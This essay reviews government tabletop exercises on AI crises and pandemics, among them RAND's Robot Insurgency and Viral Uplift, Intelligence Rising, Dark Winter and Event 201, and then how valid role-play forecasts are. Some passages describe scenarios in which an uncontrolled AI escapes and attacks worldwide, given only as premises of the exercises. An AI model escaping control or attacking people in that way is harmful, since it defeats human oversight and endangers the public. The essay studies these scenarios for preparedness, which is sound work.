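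RAND also reports that hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. Players can't have discovered this by playing, because the organisers wrote the public's reactions into the scenario, though it may be true of real propaganda. An exercise can teach players what they themselves would find difficult, such as deciding whom to blame.

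RAND says it funded Robot Insurgency from its operating income and gifts, including some made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. The synthesis on loss of control lists the same donors except Tallinn, and uses Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving. RAND paid for the economic and societal reports from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and its investment fund. It says that donors have no influence over its findings, but several of these donors have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, so their money may still have affected which questions RAND studied.

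RAND's scenarios also include a biological one, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, describe.

### Exercises for European governments

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, developed a version without a rival state. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

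In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some influence over the model's developer because it has publicly backed and funded the company. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download. Restricting FlowGPT will no longer stop the criminals, and the government has no comparable influence over the new model.

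Officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem instead of responding. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis. Acting against FlowGPT's developer was painful because it meant admitting a mistake and harming a company the state had treated as a strategic asset. Officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

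The American exercises often led participants to ask what China had done or would do, while the Europeans had to decide what to do about a domestic company. Yet both groups wanted their governments to be able to evaluate AI models without depending on the developers. Their agreement in such different circumstances makes the recommendation more convincing, although RAND was involved in both sets of exercises and many participants had probably read similar advice beforehand.

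### Whether the games teach people to expect a race

Most of the other exercises set America against China, and nearly all lead to an emergency. One objection is that players will come away expecting a race because the designers wrote one into the exercise. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 article, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite, that talk of an AI race could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

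Intelligence Rising is the most vulnerable to this objection. Its designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They also gave each team its own conditions for winning and describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. In the early game that ended in nuclear war, the American player complained that one team could win or everyone could lose, but all the teams could not win together. For the two developers deciding whether to hold back a risky model, such rules would raise the payoff for going ahead, so the designers can't treat the races that followed as a discovery about companies and governments.

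Building a crisis into an exercise creates a different bias. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, argues that games give players a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality. People who have set aside an afternoon to play cabinet members probably want to do more than wait for further information. RAND's exercises also require participants to consider what capabilities and plans they lack, and they will almost certainly think of some, particularly because they don't have to pay for them.

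The likely consequences of a real race are also less clear than the games suggest. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says that competition in military AI is likely to intensify, but that its effect on the chance of war between great powers is uncertain and may be modest. The effect depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defence, and on whether racing ends in war or in stable deterrence. Teams in Intelligence Rising often had reason to fear permanent defeat, which may have made war more tempting than it would be in reality.

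The designers have some good replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding other teams in early games, and found that those that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few options and little effect on the outcome. This is a reasonable defence of a small cast, but the facilitator decides what a team can do. If the facilitator forgot that a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, a team playing the Netherlands would seem powerless. The designers say they chose the speed of AI progress to make players consider faster progress than they expected, and that it later proved surprisingly accurate. Neither reply addresses the conditions for winning. The designers do want groups in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare the results.

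The AI Futures Project's exercise starts with a race because the organisers expect one, so it can't test whether a race will happen. But its variants change the attitudes of the US and Chinese governments, and the organisers encourage players to write their own variants. This makes it easier to see which results depend on an assumption about either government.

RAND defends its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", in Girven's words. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly in advance, so American policy will probably develop through crises, and officials should practise for them. This is a good reason to rehearse a crisis, but preparing for one costs money, so officials still need an estimate of how likely it is. A ministry that has practised only for an attack by China may also be badly prepared for a careless company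 at home, as in the European scenario.

The games can foster interest in cooperating with China as well as hostility towards it. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted China's help by the second turn, and some Two Moonshots participants preferred an understanding with China to a lead over it. After years of watching simulated races, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more worried about war and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their independence.

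However, the games could make a race more likely even if every player leaves convinced that it would be a disaster, because players may also come to expect one. In the original game between the two developers, each should hold back only if it is at least 75% confident that the other will. A company executive who has just watched several treaties collapse may want restraint more than ever, but if her confidence that a rival will hold back has dropped from 80% to 60%, she will go ahead.

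Nobody has shown that this happens. Organisers could check by asking players, before and after a game, how likely a real rival would be to keep an agreement to slow down. They could also run some games that start with a working agreement and give players a way to win together. If players lost much more confidence in the ordinary games than in the cooperative ones, the designers would have good reason to change the rules or discuss their effect in the debrief.

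## Exercises on catastrophic biological events

Organisers of pandemic exercises can draw on data from past epidemics, while organisers of AI exercises have almost no data on how their crises would unfold. Pandemic exercises therefore usually take their casualty figures from an epidemic model. This makes the scenario look less arbitrary, but someone still has to choose the model's inputs, and those choices largely determine how many people die in the scenario and which policies seem to work.

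The most important number is usually the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, and each *generation* consists of the people infected by the previous generation.

| Generation | New cases if each case infects 3 people | New cases if each case infects 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 |
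| 4 | 81 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 100,000 |

Including the first case, the slower virus has infected 364 people by the end and the faster one 111,111, about 300 times as many.

Suppose the players isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, which prevents three quarters of infections. Each case of the slower virus then infects 0.75 people on average, so the outbreak dies out, but each case of the faster one still infects 2.5, so that outbreak keeps growing. Players who make the same decision therefore look competent or helpless depending on which virus the exercise uses.

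### Dark Winter

The best-known of these exercises, Dark Winter, took place at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington on 22 and 23 June 2001. Its hosts included a Washington think tank and a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the exercise was meant to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face after a bioterrorist attack.

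About a dozen people played the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, a former CIA director played the CIA director, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Working journalists questioned them at mock press conferences. According to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, the players sat at a long table in the pit of an indoor amphitheatre while officials and experts watched.

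In *Dark Winter*, the players met three times over 13 fictional days in December 2002. Each meeting opened with briefings from organisers who played officials. The final script (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) lists four kinds of inject: briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

At the first meeting, the players learned that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City and suspected it in two other states. Terrorists had secretly infected about 3,000 people. The country had only about 12 million usable doses of vaccine, and it also faced crises in the Taiwan Strait and Southwest Asia. The players decided to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts and health workers, and to keep some doses for the armed forces.

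By the second meeting, six days later, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and the vaccine was running out. State and federal leaders argued over the remaining doses and isolating affected areas. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* quotes Keating as saying that governors would not let Washington turn their states into "leper colonies".

By the third meeting, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states, and the disease had reached 15 other countries. About 1,000 people were dead and the vaccine had run out. Advisers warned that in the worst case the fourth generation of infections could bring three million cases and one million deaths. An anonymous letter threatened further attacks unless American forces left the Persian Gulf. The exercise ended there, with the epidemic out of control. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological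 Terrorism* (2002) describes the players as having "watched helplessly".

The organisers concluded that the country needed much more vaccine, a clearer division of authority between Washington and the states, and leaders the public would trust enough to cooperate with. In *Unprepared*, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes the exercise as part of a campaign by biodefence advocates to convince officials that the threat was serious. After the attacks of September 2001, officials were very receptive, and Vice President Dick Cheney asked for a briefing on the exercise.

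### The dispute over smallpox

The projection of three million cases follows from the designers' assumption that each case would infect ten people, so the first 3,000 cases led to 30,000, then 300,000, then three million. Critics, including the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, objected that this was well above smallpox's usual rate. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer et al., 2001) assumed that each case would infect three people and noted that the historical average was below two. Gani and Leach (2001) estimated between 3.5 and 6 people per case for a modern population with little immunity.

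The fourth generation would have had 81,000 cases at a rate of 3 and 375,000 at a rate of 5, which is within Gani and Leach's range.

The designers had some evidence for a transmission rate of ten. In Yugoslavia in 1972, a returning pilgrim infected 11 people before anyone recognised the disease, and those 11 infected about 140 more. An unexpected attack could easily start the same way, especially since Americans had stopped routinely vaccinating children against smallpox around that time. But the Yugoslav outbreak was unusually bad, and it also shows why the rate should fall once the authorities respond. After they had isolated patients and begun mass vaccination, the 140 people infected only about two dozen others. The designers presented three million cases as what might happen if containment failed and no more vaccine arrived, but a player who had just seen the epidemic repeatedly double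 might well have remembered the number without those conditions.

The criticism weakens the recommendation to buy vaccine much less. Even with a rate of 3, Meltzer and colleagues thought the country should have about 40 million doses, more than three times the stock in the exercise. A quarrel between a governor and a president also doesn't depend on whether the country has 80,000 cases or three million. The assumed rate matters far more for judging how well the players did. They concentrated the vaccine on patients' contacts, a policy that had helped to eradicate smallpox. It may have failed in the exercise mainly because the designers had chosen such a fast-spreading virus. Organisers could test this by giving two groups the same decisions, one with a rate of 3 and the other with a rate of 10, and comparing the lessons they drew.

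### Clade X and Event 201

In May 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X, a one-day exercise in Washington in which ten players, including current and former politicians, advised the president about a new virus released by terrorists. The organisers broadcast it live online. They made the virus only moderately contagious and moderately deadly, and the scenario covered 20 months instead of two weeks.

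Clade X still ended far worse than Dark Winter, with about 150 million deaths worldwide. Even a disease with a moderate reproduction number can spread widely given enough time. If each case infects two people, new cases grow about a millionfold in 20 generations unless immunity, treatment or changes in behaviour slow the spread. The crucial assumption was therefore how long a vaccine would take. The organisers recommended that the United States learn to produce vaccines and drugs for new diseases within months, strengthen public health at home and abroad, and plan how to use all of its hospitals in a catastrophe. They also wanted international oversight of research that could increase the risk of a pandemic.

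The center ran Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. The 15 players included business leaders as well as the usual officials and health experts, because governments would need companies to keep medicines, travel and trade moving. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pigs to people in Brazil. People with mild symptoms passed it on, and it killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players discussed medical supplies, trade, the economy and false information.

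The organisers made seven recommendations, most of them about cooperation between governments and companies. They said, for example, that governments should arrange in advance to use companies' supply networks and should keep trade and travel going during a pandemic. They also recommended larger international stockpiles and more support for vaccine development, and asked governments and media companies to prepare to counter misinformation.

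The scenario assumed that no vaccine could be ready within a year. In the COVID-19 pandemic that followed, regulators authorised the first vaccines about a year after the outbreak began. A planner who relied on the scenario's timetable would have prepared too little for early vaccine distribution. The assumption was still reasonable in 2019, when no one had developed a vaccine for a new disease so quickly.

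### The Munich exercises

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, brought pandemic exercises to the Munich Security Conference. Political and military leaders from several countries already attend this annual conference, and an organiser would struggle to assemble such a group otherwise.

The first exercise, in 2019, simulated a deliberate plague attack. According to NTI, participants disagreed about how much attention and money to devote to finding the attackers during the outbreak. An investigation uses laboratories and experts that doctors also need, but a government that cannot identify an attacker may find it harder to deter the next one. NTI's recommendations covered international coordination, information sharing, investigation and financing.

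In the 2021 exercise, an unusual strain of monkeypox killed about 270 million people. One fictional country imposed strict measures early, while another tried to keep its economy open and did much worse. NTI recommended that governments agree in advance on triggers for early action, and that the World Health Organization (WHO) create a graded system of pandemic alerts. These may be good ideas, and experience with COVID-19 gives some support for acting early. But the designers had written the success of early measures into the scenario. The two countries might have had much more similar outcomes if the virus had spread before symptoms appeared or if people had ignored the rules.

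In 2025 NTI held its fifth exercise at Munich, this time on the combination of AI and biology. NTI (2025) says the exercise brought together leaders from government, industry and civil society. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* concludes that AI is making it easier for malicious actors to cause harm and increasing how much harm is possible, and that existing security arrangements are not equipped to deal with this. It also identifies several points at which governments and others could intervene, and calls for action soon.

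NTI lists the plausibility of its fictional pandemic among the exercise's findings. The experts involved found the scenario deeply concerning, but the exercise took the scenario as given and so did not test whether it was plausible. Supporting the claim that AI is lowering barriers requires evidence about what people can do with and without AI.

### Polaris tests a network

WHO's Exercise Polaris was aimed at the people who would carry out an emergency response, whereas in most of these exercises a few leaders discuss what they would tell others to do. On 3 and 4 April 2025, more than 15 countries and over 20 health agencies and networks tested the Global Health Emergency Corps for the first time (WHO, 2025). The corps is a framework for connecting countries' emergency health workers and sending teams where they are needed.

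In a WHO exercise, more than 350 experts responded to an outbreak of "mammothpox", a fictional relative of smallpox and mpox, according to The Independent's *WHO tests the world's pandemic response with fictional 'mammothpox' outbreak*. A made-up disease was good enough to test whether one country can get the right information or a team of nurses from another, because organisers need only a rough idea of how fast the disease spreads.

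WHO repeated the exercise on 22 and 23 April 2026 with 26 countries and territories, 600 experts and over 25 partners, according to Emergency Services Ireland's *Simulated Response Exercise Prepares for Tomorrow's Emergencies*. Each country activated its emergency coordination structure and worked under conditions that EMPHNET's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* describes as real-life. Channel Africa reports that participants also explored AI tools for planning the health workforce. WHO expects countries to use the lessons in their own plans for training and sending staff, and intends to hold more Polaris exercises.

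WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the second exercise had shown what countries could do when they acted together. More countries took part than in 2025, which is some evidence that the first group found it worthwhile. WHO could check whether the network is improving by measuring the same things each time, such as how many hours a country takes to share a case report or find a team to send. Fast responses in an exercise would still not show whether countries would send staff abroad in a real pandemic, when they might need them at home.

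### Pegasus tests a government

Britain's Exercise Pegasus was larger still, with thousands of participants. Ministers announced it as the biggest pandemic simulation in the country's history, involving every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Earlier British planning, including Exercise Cygnus in 2016, had concentrated on influenza, but Pegasus simulated a pandemic caused by a new *enterovirus*, from a family of viruses that usually cause mild illness but sometimes lead to meningitis or paralysis.

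The organisers first tested some of the problems in a smaller tabletop called Exercise Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that participants complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources in feedback from 17 local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency planning in each area. The organisers planned to use this feedback in designing Pegasus, which is an easy way to keep a national exercise from just rediscovering what local officials already know.

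Pegasus took place on three days spaced three weeks apart, from 18 September to 30 October 2025. The first day covered the emergence of the virus, the second attempts to contain it, and the third efforts to limit the damage. Because the dates and phases were fixed in advance, participants probably could not have stopped the outbreak on the second day, however well they did. The exercise could still show whether departments shared information or gave each other conflicting instructions, but not how likely containment was to work.

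The UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) reports the government's claim that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and transmission routes. This is probably true of lessons about communication between departments, but less so of lessons about controlling the disease. Suppose each case would otherwise infect three people, and officials isolate everyone as soon as they have symptoms. If a tenth of infections happen before symptoms appear, each case infects only 0.3 people on average and the outbreak ends, but if half do, each case infects 1.5 people and the outbreak grows. A country that practises with the first kind of disease may rely too much on isolating the sick.

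Pegasus has already contributed to policy, though it is hard to say how much. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from the exercise, but also on COVID-19 and the public inquiry into it. The strategy comes with about £1 billion of investment in health protection, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. It includes better services for mass testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of laboratory supplies and faster data sharing, as National Health Executive reports. Officials could have seen the need for many of these measures from COVID-19 alone.

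Pegasus also includes a recovery phase, which most exercises leave out. A minister told the House of Lords in January that the government planned to run this phase in summer 2026 and promised a full report the following winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Recovery deserves its own exercise because it involves different decisions, such as when to lift restrictions and how hospitals should treat patients whose operations they postponed.

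### RAND's Viral Uplift

RAND's Viral Uplift combined the biological and AI exercises. Shenk and colleagues ran it ten times in RAND's usual two-turn format, with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists.

In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants must respond to a disease that is already spreading while trying to prevent a worse one. The first disaster is an accident, whereas the players in Dark Winter knew that an enemy had attacked them. Punishing whoever was responsible might do nothing to stop the others seeking such weapons.

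Participants' advice depended on four judgements, one of which was whether AI is a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer". If AI mainly helps groups that are already dangerous, governments can expand what they already do, such as watching those groups and preparing for outbreaks. If it gives the same capability to many people who never had it, governments face a different problem, because intelligence agencies cannot watch that many people.

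This affects another question that shaped participants' advice, which was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting a model can stop users unknown to the authorities, but it also affects legitimate researchers and does little if a similar model is freely available elsewhere, as European officials found in the FlowGPT exercise. Targeting particular groups leaves everyone else unaffected but requires the government to know who is in those groups.

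Participants also had to decide what would justify escalation and what threats might deter others from acquiring such weapons. The accident makes these decisions harder. If a government threatens severe retaliation for any release, a country that has an accident has a strong reason to hide it, and other countries may lose the days when they could have contained the virus. If the government promises leniency for accidents, an attacker may claim to have had one. A sensible policy might punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself, though this would work only if investigators could usually detect concealment.

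The last judgement was how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Many tools that could help someone cause a pandemic also help people develop vaccines and treatments. Someone who expects frequent attacks will accept more restrictions than someone who mainly fears a natural disease for which researchers need better drugs.

Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. If cases double every five days, officials who learn of an outbreak 15 days sooner face one an eighth the size. Surveillance is also useful whether a virus comes from a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an animal, so participants could support it without first agreeing on the other questions.

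They also asked for ways to monitor and analyse the spread of these weapons, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence. Shenk and colleagues propose playbooks for using these capabilities in a crisis. An early warning system will sometimes be wrong, so a government would need such a playbook to decide, for example, who may act on a warning before scientists have confirmed it.

The scenario may have somewhat favoured surveillance. Once a virus has escaped by accident, it is too late to deter the person responsible, but surveillance can still detect the next outbreak quickly. Some groups could instead play a version in which intelligence agencies learn of a planned attack before anyone is infected. If they also put surveillance first, the recommendation would be much stronger. RAND could also give participants a fixed budget to make them choose between surveillance and more intelligence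 officers.

### What organisers keep back

A realistic account of an attack in a biological exercise could help someone carry one out, a risk that most other exercises don't pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called risks of harm from spreading true information *information hazards*.

Organisers can avoid most of the danger because players rarely need technical detail. A person playing a health minister needs to know how fast a disease spreads, how many patients die and whether a vaccine exists, but not how anyone obtained or made the pathogen. Fictional diseases such as mammothpox make this easier to leave out, and the enterovirus in Pegasus came from a fictional island. The public summary of Viral Uplift says that AI generated the virus but otherwise describes only the consequences. When a discussion needs specialist knowledge, organisers can restrict it to a few experts and give players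 only their conclusions.

Organisers have less reason to keep the epidemic model secret. Critics most need the reproduction number, the death rate, the timing of symptoms and the assumed effect of each policy, and an attacker could not learn from these how to cause an outbreak. The dispute about Dark Winter was possible because the designers had published their transmission rate, and the dispute helped readers see which lessons depended on that rate. Readers cannot check a death toll if organisers publish it without the assumptions behind it.

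When the organisers of Dark Winter publicised the vaccine shortage, they gave Congress a reason to buy more vaccine, but they also told potential attackers that the country was poorly protected. Publishing was probably right, because the government could fix the shortage and was unlikely to do so without pressure. If a weakness would take many years to fix, or if only insiders know about it, organisers might do better to tell the responsible officials privately and publish a more general finding.

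Even warnings without technical detail can draw attention to a weapon. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999 that his group had become interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed alarm about them. This is a reason to avoid advertising an attack as easy or certain to succeed, especially in a scenario whose designers chose the worst plausible assumptions. It is a weaker reason to stop holding exercises, because terrorists and governments have long known about these weapons.

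### How Event 201 became a conspiracy theory

Within about three months of Event 201, a real coronavirus was spreading from China. People began to claim that the organisers had predicted the pandemic or planned it. Those already inclined to believe in a plot were suspicious of the Gates Foundation's involvement, the recommendations on misinformation and the participation of the head of China's disease control agency. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became the US health secretary, devoted a chapter of his 2021 book *The Real Anthony Fauci* to pandemic exercises, which he portrayed as rehearsals for authoritarian control.

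The Johns Hopkins center replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction. It had said at the time that the coronavirus was fictional, and it had chosen the scenario to show what problems a severe pandemic would cause. It added that the figures in its model did not resemble those of the new virus and that it was not now predicting 65 million deaths.

This answers the claim about prediction, but someone who believes in a plot can say that the planners would deny it anyway. A better answer is that the coincidence was not very surprising. Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, so they were an obvious choice for an exercise. Suppose organisers around the world hold ten prominent pandemic exercises a year, and each has a 10% chance of using a coronavirus. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After a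 coronavirus pandemic, people remember the coronavirus exercise and forget the others, such as Crimson Contagion, an American government influenza exercise held the same year.

The same thing happened to NTI. In its 2021 exercise, a fictional monkeypox outbreak began in May 2022, and a real outbreak of the disease, now called mpox, drew worldwide attention that same month. NTI replied that experts had documented the risk for years and that the timing was a coincidence. The real strain was far less deadly than the fictional one, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the scenario.

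Organisers could reduce the problem by using invented diseases, as WHO did with a virus from a mammoth, though players may take these less seriously than a coronavirus. They could also hold exercises in secret, but this would probably make matters worse if someone found out. The Event 201 organisers published their scenario and recordings, which gave conspiracy theorists plenty of material to quote out of context. But it also let anyone check that the fictional virus came from pigs in Brazil and that the players had discussed how to respond to a pandemic rather than how to start one.

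## What an exercise can show about the real world

Many organisers want to draw conclusions about the real world from their exercises, although the organisers of Event 201 had to insist that they had predicted nothing. The *validity* of an exercise is how far its result supports such a conclusion, and the same exercise can have high validity for one claim and almost none for another.

The ministry that wanted to know how quickly it and two AI companies would warn each other about a dangerous failure might draw three kinds of conclusion from its exercise. The first is about the structure of the problem, meaning who has which powers, information and incentives. An example is that companies have no legal duty to report a failure within the hour. The second is about how people in a role decide, such as that a chief executive in this position would tell the ministry but not her rival. The third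 is about what will happen, such as that the ministry will hear about the next real failure too late.

One run can be enough for a claim about structure, because the exercise only has to raise the claim, which someone can then check elsewhere. If the claim is about reporting rules, for example, a lawyer can look them up in an afternoon. If no document settles the question, organisers can change one assumption and run the exercise again to see whether the problem remains. But they can't discover a structure that they wrote into the script.

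If an exercise is meant to show how people would decide in the real world, its players should resemble the real decision-makers, or there should be evidence that other people decide in much the same way. The players also need information and pressures similar to those the decision-makers would face, and the organisers need enough runs to distinguish a tendency from chance. The best evidence comes from testing the method on past cases where the real decision is known.

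To predict events, organisers also need to know how likely the starting situation is. Even if RAND's Robot Insurgency showed exactly what a cabinet would do after a worldwide attack by an uncontrolled AI, it would not show how likely such an attack is.

### Role-play as a way to forecast decisions

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, tested role-play on past cases. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave people descriptions of six real conflicts that they were unlikely to recognise, such as a nurses' pay dispute, and a list of decisions the parties might have reached. Some participants, mostly students, simply picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists did the same by e-mail, and Green expected them to use their expertise. (He wrote to 558 of them, and 21 took part.)

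Other participants, also mostly students, acted the conflict out. Each read a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. They then formed groups with one person in each role and negotiated, often for up to an hour, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted each group's decision as one forecast. Forecasts from role-play were right 64% of the time, those from game theorists 37% and those from unaided judgement 28%. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

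Two commentaries on the study suggested that game theorists might forecast other kinds of conflict more accurately. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for these three conflicts and for five of the original six.

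| Conflict | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers argue over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
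| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people would have guessed this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners what they expected. The typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play by novices.

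A single role-play was still wrong more than a third of the time. Repeating it and taking the most common decision gave the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

Acting out roles seems to matter more than thinking about them. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to consider how each party would see its situation, without acting it out. The participants' forecasts were right about a third of the time, barely better than chance. This fits Schelling's view that a game can produce something analysis can't, although he was writing about discovering possibilities, and the people in Green's experiments chose from a list.

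The comparison with game theorists is less convincing than the one with chance. The game theorists worked unpaid, spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study, and apparently built no formal models, so Green tested their judgement rather than game theory. He also dropped a case from the 2002 study in which they had beaten the role-players by 84% to 76%. The case concerned a drug company's board, and nobody played an opposing party. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong, who had supplied much of the original data, argues for leaving it out and says the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is about conflicts between parties, but doing so makes the results look more consistent.

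Other methods may come closer to role-play in accuracy. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who listed similar past conflicts and their outcomes were right 45% of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the lists of options were written after the conflict was over. A writer who knows the result may unintentionally describe the conflict so that the result makes sense. Everyone read the same descriptions, so this doesn't easily explain why role-play did better, but it may have raised all the scores. Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample and recommends testing conflicts that are still unresolved. In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), an earlier reply to his critics, he maintained that their concerns did not threaten his preference for role-play, and on the evidence from these cases he is probably right.

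Prediction should be harder in AI exercises than in these cases. Most students can imagine wanting a pay rise, but they have much less idea how a president would react to news that an AI had escaped. Green's players also chose from three to six possible decisions and had to get only one right. Players in an open game can do almost anything, and their decisions add up. A game with five decisions, each with a 62% chance of matching reality, would match on all five only about 9% of the time.

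Stories of successful games are weaker evidence than Green's experiments. People have little reason to remember a game that misled its players, so the stories can't show how often games succeed. In one story, told by Green, executives at a New Zealand electricity company role-played their competitors, disbelieved the result and later found that it had been right. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes another, in which senior American officers in a Vietnam-era role-play found that not bombing North Vietnam worked better than bombing it.

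### Why imagined futures come to seem likely

Green's role-players forecast a decision by making it. If organisers instead ask people to imagine several futures and then judge how likely each one is, the exercise can make their forecasts worse. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments with this method. In one, experts worked through possible futures for Canada, including some in which Quebec became independent. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

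A theory from psychology explains how this can happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argue in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain *support*, the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If *s*(*A*) is the support for one description and *s*(*B*) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of *A* is

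*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Suppose an expert is judging four futures, exactly one of which will happen. Each has a support of 1, so she gives each a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. She then spends an hour thinking of ways the first future could come about, and its support doubles to 2. The other three still have a combined support of 3, so she gives the first 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The next day she does the same for the second future. By then the details of the first have faded and its support is back to 1, so she gives the second 40% too. After four days, her four estimates add up to 160%, though she has learned nothing new about the world.

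If she had kept all four futures equally in mind, each would have had a support of 2 and a probability of 25%, as before. Organisers can therefore reduce the problem by asking about all the futures together and requiring the answers to add up to 100%. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting project that included this rule in its scenario training. The rule makes the answers consistent but doesn't make them accurate, because participants may still give too much probability to a future they spent all afternoon on and too little to futures nobody mentioned.

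The effect isn't universal. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz report conditions in which people's probabilities add up to less than one (*A note on superadditive probability judgment*). Someone who struggles to think of any way a future could happen may well underestimate its probability.

In Tetlock's exercises, the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of explaining everything with one, were the most prone to inflating probabilities. Foxes were otherwise his better forecasters, partly because they change their minds more readily. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory required, compared with 19% for experts with one big idea, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The same openness probably makes foxes take each imagined future more seriously. An organiser who selects open-minded people for a scenario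 workshop may therefore be choosing those it is most likely to mislead.

Role-play avoids part of this problem if organisers count what players do. Each game ends in only one way, so the shares of games with each ending add up to 100%. If organisers ask players afterwards how likely such a crisis is in reality, they may get inflated answers, as Tetlock did. They would do better to ask before the game, or to ask people who have not played.

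### What repeating an exercise shows

All four groups that played RAND's Robot Insurgency ended up wanting China's help. If a share *p* of similar groups would want it, and the games were independent, the chance that all four would is *p*⁴, which is at least 5% when *p* is about 47% or more. So at 95% confidence, the share of similar groups that would want China's help could be anywhere from about 47% to 100%.

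For 43 out of 43, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 93%. Even a lower limit of 90% requires 29 matching games in a row, which is more than most organisers will ever run with one scenario.

The calculation also assumes that organisers decided beforehand what to count. If they search the notes from four games for anything the games had in common, they will almost certainly find something. Suppose they look for 20 things, each with an even chance of happening in any game. Each has a one in 16 chance of happening in all four, so on average slightly more than one of the 20 will. Organisers can avoid counting such coincidences as evidence by looking for patterns in the first few games and counting them only in later ones.

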